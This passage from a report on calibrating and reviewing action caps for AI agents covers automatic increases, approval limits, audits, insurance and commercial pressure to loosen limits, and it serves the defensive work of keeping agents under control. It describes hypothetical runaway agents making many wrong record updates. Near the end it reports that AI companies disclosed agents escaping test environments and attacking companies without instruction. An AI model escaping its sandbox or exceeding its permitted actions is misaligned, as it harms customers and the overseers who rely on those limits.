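The enforcement cases are also a selective sample. Regulators published them because controls had failed, and nobody published a matching list of firms whose procedures prevented an incident. The cases are convincing evidence of how limits fail, but a company can't use them to estimate how much harm a better procedure would prevent or how much useful work it would delay.

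### Automatic increases

Cloud providers set quotas on how much computing a customer can use, and some can raise a quota automatically when the customer gets close to it. This suits them because higher use usually means a growing customer who will pay for it. An agent that gets close to its action cap, however, may equally be starting to run out of control.

Suppose software checks the customer-records agent every five minutes and raises the refill rate by 25% whenever recent use is above 80% of it. The slow runaway starts with a full bucket:

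| Minutes since the runaway began | Refill rate after the check | Permits left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 200 |
| 5 | 375 | 150 |
| 10 | 469 | 106 |
| 15 | 586 | 70 |
| 20 | 732 | 44 |
| 25 | 916 | 30 |

The cap would have tripped after 20 minutes without the automatic increases. With them, the bucket still holds 30 permits when it starts refilling faster than the runaway agent uses permits, so it never empties. The software has made the same five increases that a human approver took five months to make. If somebody notices after 12 hours, the extra wrong updates cost $52,500.

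A slower, more limited version could work. The software might raise the refill rate at most once a month, never above 400, and only using hours that a person has confirmed as normal. At 400, the two runaways make about 65 more wrong updates a year than at 300, which costs about $325. The increase is worthwhile if it prevents one false trip a year.

Automatic decreases are less dangerous, since a cap that is slightly too low usually causes a false trip or two. The cap still needs a minimum, so that a false reading of zero, like the one behind Google's 2020 outage, can't stop the agent.

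### Limiting the number of requests

A company can also limit how many requests one person reviews, since people seem to read requests less carefully the more of them they get. The studies of approval fatigue don't establish what that limit should be for cap increases.

Thirty agents under design C would trip their caps about 240 times a year, or 4.6 times a week, including real runaways. Suppose each trip leads to one request, requests arrive at random, and one person handles at most ten a week. Fewer than one request a year would then exceed that limit. If the limit were five a week, about 35 requests a year would exceed it, and if each delay costs another $400, the company would lose about $14,000 a year. Month-end requests arrive together, so the real figures would be worse unless scheduled allowances cover most of those jobs.

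If every cap were set at the 99th percentile, the same agents would make about 38 requests a week. A limit of ten a week would leave 28 unanswered, and the losses from halted jobs would far exceed what the limit could save. The company would need to set better caps before imposing the limit.

Requests over the limit should go to a second trained approver, or the agents should stay halted. If the software approved these requests automatically, the limit would fail exactly when many agents were in trouble at once. A limit also encourages people to ask for one large permanent increase instead of several small temporary ones, which is another reason to grant permanent increases only at the review.

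### The periodic review

A quarterly review would have caught the monthly increases in time, because the slow runaway still trips the cap after three of them. An annual review would come seven months after the runaway had stopped tripping the cap. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* provides a precedent for regular checks. It requires firms that give clients direct access to a market to base the clients' limits on an initial check and periodic reviews.

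The reviewer needs five measures:

| Measure | Value for the customer-records agent | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom (refill rate divided by a busy normal hour) | 1.4 | above 2 |
| Share of trips that were real | 2 of 8 in a year | a clear fall from one year to the next |
| Share of requests approved | depends on the requests | nearly all approved, including poor ones |
| Age of open exceptions | none past its end time | any that has outlasted its job |
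| Updates before a simulated runaway trips | 300 (slow) and 213 (fast) | more than before, or no trip |

Headroom is the quickest thing to check. If the work doesn't grow, headroom rises from 1.4 to 2.7 after three monthly increases and to almost 20 after a year. When it reaches about 4.1, the refill rate matches the slow runaway's action rate.

A cap can also be too loose even when its headroom looks normal. If approved bursts enter the baseline, the busy hour and the cap rise together, and headroom stays at 1.4. The reviewer should therefore also divide the cap by the busy hour from a year earlier. Headroom doesn't account for the burst allowance either. Designs A and C both have a headroom of 1.4, but the slow runaway makes nine times as many wrong updates under A.

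The share of trips that are real is based on very few events, perhaps two in a quarter, so one quarter's figure is weak evidence. A low share also isn't enough reason to raise the cap, because most trips are false even under the cheapest design.

A high approval rate is just as hard to interpret, since the requests may all have been good. One way to check is to plant a bad request now and then, such as one for a permanent increase with no stated volume, and see whether the approver refuses it. With four planted requests a year, an approver who has a 50% chance of catching each one will still catch all four about one time in sixteen, so the test is better at finding a careless approver than at proving that one is careful. The software must prevent an approved test request from changing the real cap.

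Repeating the simulated runaway can reveal faults that a list of settings would not show. In January 2021, Citigroup asked its engineers to switch off a control that duplicated another one. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a software bug also disabled a separate check for repeated orders. This had no visible effect until May, when one client's order set off about 600 orders a second. The firm had sent more than a million by the time staff stopped them. Its monitoring missed the surge because the disabled check could no longer raise an alert.

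A test of the whole chain after the January change might have caught the bug. The regulator criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following orders from one system to the next. The simulated runaway for the customer-records agent should likewise go through the real limiter, the real alert and the real halt.

Citigroup also reviewed its thresholds every year and required the person responsible for each one to justify it. An independent team was supposed to challenge these justifications, but an outside review found that there wasn't always evidence that it had. The reviewer of an action cap should record which justifications they questioned and what they changed.

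If a review takes four hours at $80 an hour, four reviews a year cost $1,280 per agent. Six requests bring the cost of the whole procedure to about $1,760. The fifth monthly increase alone added about $48,700 a year, so the procedure would pay for itself if it kept such an increase from taking effect for 13 days a year. With the daily cap in place, the increase added only about $4,700 a year, so the procedure would have to keep it from taking effect for about four and a half months a year. For an agent that only looks things up, a yearly check of headroom is probably enough.

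Lowering a cap that has drifted upwards can interrupt work that now depends on the higher limit. Before enforcing the lower cap, the reviewer can replay the last three months of actions against it and run it in shadow mode through a month-end. While the higher cap is still in force, a daily cap limits the damage.

### Events that call for a new baseline

Some changes shouldn't wait for the next review:

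- a new model, or a major update to the present one
- a new tool, or a tool that does more with each call
- new kinds of work, or a large gain or loss of customers
- permission to start sub-agents, or to start more of them
- a change in how the log counts actions
- a runaway that the cap missed

Trading firms face a similar requirement when they update their software. Article 5 of the regulation on trading firms, which the FCA reproduces in its handbook, requires them to have clear methods for testing an algorithm before they first use it or substantially update it. The rule covers testing rather than remeasuring normal use, but the reason is similar, since old results may not apply to new software.

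The most dangerous of these changes may be one that lowers the agent's call count without reducing its work. Suppose a new tool lets the customer-records agent update 50 records in one call. The month-end job falls from 2,700 calls to 54, false trips almost disappear, and nobody asks for an increase. But a full bucket of 200 permits now lets the agent get 10,000 records wrong, which would cost $50,000. The company should either require one permit for each record or, until it has a new baseline, cut the bucket to 4 calls, the refill rate to 6 an hour, and the month-end allowance in the same proportion.

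## Commercial pressure to loosen caps

The review procedure for the customer-records agent is worthwhile if the company counts all the damage a runaway agent could do. But the people who want a looser cap often bear only part of that damage, and whenever the cap wrongly stops the agent, it delays their own work.

Design C, with its small bucket and scheduled month-end allowance, costs the team using the agent about $2,000 a year more in false trips than design A. About $8,200 of the damage it prevents would fall on the database staff who correct wrong updates, and the other $12,300 or so could fall on customers. The company as a whole should choose C, but a team leader who looks only at the team's own costs would choose A.

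False trips are also easier to notice than the wrong updates a cap prevents, because a false trip makes invoices late and somebody has to explain why.

### Two firms that compete on speed

Competition can also push a whole company to loosen its caps. Suppose, with invented figures, that two firms sell the same service and each chooses a tight or a loose cap for its agents. A firm that loosens its cap works faster and takes $3 million a year in profit from a rival that keeps a tight one. If both loosen, these gains cancel out. A loose cap also lets runaway agents do more damage, which is expected to cost the firm $2 million a year and others, such as its customers, $4 million.

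The table shows one firm's yearly result, in millions of dollars, compared with both firms staying tight.

| The firm's choice | Rival stays tight | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Stays tight | 0 | −3 |
| Loosens and pays only its own losses | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Loosens and also pays for harm to others | 3 − 6 = −3 | 0 − 6 = −6 |

If firms pay only their own losses, each is $1 million better off loosening its caps, whatever its rival does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms loosen their caps and each ends up $2 million worse off than if both had kept them tight. Other people lose $8 million.

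If liability law makes each firm pay for the harm it causes others, keeping caps tight leaves a firm $3 million better off whatever its rival does. Courts wouldn't have to recover the full $4 million of that harm. Once a firm bears more than a quarter of it, loosening caps is unprofitable because the firm's total loss exceeds the $3 million it can gain.

The result depends on several other assumptions:

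- **Speed only moves profit from one firm to the other.** If loose caps also created new value, both firms could gain by loosening. Each would need more than $2 million of new value to come out ahead, and more than $6 million to outweigh the harm to others as well.
- **Neither firm responds to the other's choice.** Two firms that could see each other's caps might both stay tight for years, because each would expect the other to follow if it loosened. But outsiders can rarely see a company's caps.
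- **Managers take rare losses seriously.** An expected loss of $2 million a year could be a 2% chance of losing $100 million. A manager who stays for three years has a 94% chance of never seeing it.
- **The firm can pay.** In the same bad year, the harm to others would be $200 million. If the firm has only $100 million, its own loss already uses that up, so liability adds nothing to what it expects to lose and loosening pays again.

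The law on harm from agents is still unsettled. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), a report on US liability and insurance, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, which would make a firm pay even if nobody could prove it had been careless. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal from researchers at Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind and elsewhere to use arrangements like escrow and insurance to protect people who use agents for financial transactions. The researchers think the main weakness of such transactions today is that nobody has to pay if something goes wrong.

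A legal minimum that binds both firms would also remove the dilemma, because neither could win business by loosening its cap. The EU's rules on trading firms work this way, although they let each firm choose its own number.

### Targets for output and AI use

The best measured case of commercial pressure involves human review instead of an action cap. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which others can review before it joins the main code.)

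By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically.

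The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the extra output but not the loss of review. A target for the number of jobs an agent finishes would have the same flaw. Raising the cap might help a team meet the target, but the figures wouldn't show how much more damage a runaway agent could do.

The study doesn't show that the target weakened review. Output hardly changed when the company announced the target, and grew as individual developers started using AI and then used it more. The amount of code alone could have overwhelmed the reviewers. The weaker review had no visible effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, though He and colleagues warn that this measure can miss defects and long-term maintenance problems. The company had no token limits on its AI tools, so it had none to loosen.

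*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides a broader check, using public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. Because the rate was already low, much of that group's gap has a cause other than agents. Less review may therefore be a habit of certain heavy contributors more than a general effect of AI.

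Some companies have set targets for AI use itself. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. According to the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*, Amazon engineers began deploying agents just to climb internal leaderboards that ranked staff by AI use. Amazon told employees in May 2026 to stop using AI for its own sake and has since scrapped the leaderboard, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*.

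A leaderboard like this can also raise an action cap without anyone asking for an increase, if the company bases the cap on a log that includes these pointless runs.

Direct statements about loosening limits are anecdotal and concern budgets. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president, told the Financial Times that "our engineers want more tokens" and that the company had to find a way to pay for them. The Next Web quotes an engineering leader at Databricks, a data software company, who said its engineers still had an unlimited AI budget. Neither said that their company had raised a safety cap to work faster. The two-firm example plausibly explains the pressure on action caps, but these reports don't show how often companies give in to it.

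### Firms that tightened limits after large bills

Uber instead limited each employee to $1,500 a month in token spending on each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The Financial Times reports that Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget by April. Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* reports that Uber's technology chief had said the company was "back to the drawing board". Walmart also capped the number of tokens employees could use on its internal coding agent after usage rose sharply.

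Stories of much larger bills are harder to check. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reports that one company spent half a billion dollars in a month because it hadn't limited usage of its employees' Claude licences. The source is an unnamed consultant talking about an unnamed client. In Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (2026), a Databricks co-founder says he has seen companies accidentally spend tens of millions of dollars in a month. Databricks was launching a product to limit such spending, so it had an interest in publicising these cases.

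These firms tightened limits when the cost appeared on their own bills. In the two-firm example, a firm whose own expected loss rose from $2 million to more than $3 million would likewise do better to keep its caps tight, even without liability. We can't conclude from this that the firms would do the same if a runaway agent mostly harmed customers.

Spending limits also don't necessarily prevent that harm. Suppose each update by the customer-records agent costs one cent in tokens. A $1,500 budget would allow 150,000 wrong updates, causing $750,000 of damage at $5 each. The fast runaway would take about 31 hours to use up the budget. The same budget would have stopped Mandiant's accounting agent in under two minutes, after about 450 calls, because each call cost about $3.33. A spending limit can therefore replace an action cap only if the damage from each action is roughly in line with its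 price.

AI vendors also limit how much a customer can use on each subscription. These allowances are part of what the customer buys, and vendors compete on them. Under30CEO, a business site that isn't a strong source on this, reports that OpenAI cancelled a planned cut to its limits and doubled the usage on some subscriptions. If that is right, it shows why a company shouldn't rely on a vendor's allowance to stop its agents, since the vendor could double it overnight for commercial reasons. It doesn't show whether OpenAI loosened a safety cap. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* treats rate limits as a security measure that restricts how much an agent can affect, which is the purpose of an action cap.

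### Pauses by AI companies

AI companies have also accepted delays for safety reasons, but those decisions were about developing models, so they are only an analogy for action caps.

Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the reasoning of the tight firm in the two-firm example, for which caution is a bigger disadvantage when its rival carries on. But a pledge about when to stop building more powerful models is very different from a limit on one agent's updates, so the change isn't evidence that Anthropic loosened any action cap.

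Later that year, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

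Both companies paused even though competitors could keep working, so competitive pressure doesn't always stop a company from slowing down. But they paused after embarrassing incidents, when continuing could have lost them customers or brought in regulators. Like Uber when it set its spending cap, they acted once the problem affected them directly. The pauses are weaker evidence of what a company will do before its loose cap has caused any trouble.

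### Insurance and audit requirements

Insurance could make a firm pay for a loose cap before anything goes wrong, but only if the premium depends on the cap. If an insurer covered each firm's own $2 million loss in the two-firm example and charged the same premium for either cap, a firm would gain $3 million by loosening its cap, instead of $1 million. Keeping the tight cap would be more profitable only if the premium for a loose cap were more than $3 million higher. An insurer would have reason to charge that much only if the policy also covered harm to others.

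Insurers don't yet seem close to this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that most of insurers' exposure to agents is still unpriced, while exclusions are growing. Claims Journal's article, a Reuters report based partly on interviews with executives, explains that insurers have few past claims on which to base prices. It mentions no insurer that requires a cap on agents' actions as a condition of cover.

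A runaway may not count as an insured event at all, because many cyber policies cover intrusions, and an agent that damages records it was allowed to change has not broken in. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* makes this point about agents that delete records using valid credentials, and adds that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Gaps like these leave more of the loss with the company, so a company that knows about them has a reason to keep its cap tight.

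The insurer QBE recommends "usage alerts and spending caps" in *Understanding LLMjacking* (2025), its guide to preventing criminals from using a company's AI access at the company's expense. This advice is not a condition of insurance. According to Life Insurance International, QBE has also drafted wording under which a $5 million cyber policy would pay only about $250,000 for this kind of theft.

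Audits come closer to requiring an action cap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes a private standard for agents called AIUC-1. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the standard's controls, which include "enforcing rate limits and transaction caps for autonomous tool use". The standard also calls for outside experts to test agents' tool calls at least every three months.

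The control doesn't specify what the limits should be. After thirteen monthly increases of 25%, the customer-records agent would still have a cap, but neither runaway would reach it. An auditor who checked only that a limit existed could pass that cap, much as Merrill Lynch's reviews passed its oversized order limits. AIUC's example of a good audit is stricter because it includes test results, acceptance criteria and the remaining risk, but the company still decides whether that risk is acceptable.

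AIUC hopes to link the audit to the price of insurance. In Fortune (2025), Kvist of AIUC compares the link to the discount drivers get for airbags and says systems that pass the audit could get better terms. This is the company's plan and doesn't show that insurers already charge less for a tight cap. AIUC also discloses a commercial interest in companies using outside audits.

A customer could write a stronger requirement into its contract with a firm that runs agents. For the customer-records agent, the contract might require that a simulated slow runaway trips the cap within 300 updates, and that the firm repeats the test every quarter and tells the customer before raising the cap. The customer could then see some of what the two-firm example assumes outsiders can't see.

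### How much a tight cap slows a firm

Managers may resist all this because they believe a tight cap would make their firm uncompetitive. For the customer-records agent, most of the delay comes from poor calibration. Suppose each false trip delays a job by four hours while someone investigates and resets the agent:

| Cap | False trips a year | Delay a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly cap at the 99th percentile | 64 | 256 hours |
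| Design D (small bucket, no schedule) | 18 | 72 hours |
| Design C (small bucket, month-end schedule) | 6 | 24 hours |
| Design C with a schedule for the quarterly price job too | 2 | 8 hours |
| Design A (large bucket all year) | 1 | 4 hours |

In the fourth row, we assume that the quarterly price job causes four of C's six false trips. A manager who compares D with A would attribute 68 hours of delay a year to the tight cap. Scheduled allowances for two known jobs would remove 64 of those hours, so the smaller bucket itself causes four.

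If the $3 million advantage in the two-firm example came entirely from those 68 hours and shrank in proportion, it would fall to about $180,000. That is far less than the $2 million a loose firm expects to lose, so loosening would no longer pay even without liability. Better calibration can therefore remove much of the commercial pressure as well as the delay.

Scheduled allowances help much less at a firm that repairs customers' systems in emergencies, where a four-hour wait for approval would make a three-hour repair take more than twice as long. Such a firm has a more convincing complaint about tight caps, unless it pays an approver to be on call.

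A long project falls in between. The port of Bun took 11 days, so one four-hour halt would have added about 1.5%, and ten would have added 15%. Approving an allowance for the whole project before it began would avoid most of that delay.

There is little published evidence on how much caps slow firms down. The Next Web warns that caps can hold back the productivity gains that justified spending on AI, but it gives no measurements. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, estimates from his own heavy use alone that he would have about $500 a month to spare on each tool under Uber's cap.

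The company that He and colleagues studied is a better comparison because it had no token limits. In April 2026, when output per developer had doubled, it spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, well below Uber's $1,500 cap, so that cap might have had little effect on the typical developer there. But some heavy users probably spent more than the average, and the company's spending had risen twentyfold in nine months, so the same cap could soon have become a real constraint. It would already constrain the heaviest-spending firms, where spending is $7,500 per employee a month, according to The Next Web.

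Even with unlimited tokens, that company's developers had to wait for reviewers. After the company set its target, pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones without the label. Letting agents produce more code would have added to the reviewers' work, and the company could have sped up review only by hiring more reviewers or checking less of the code.
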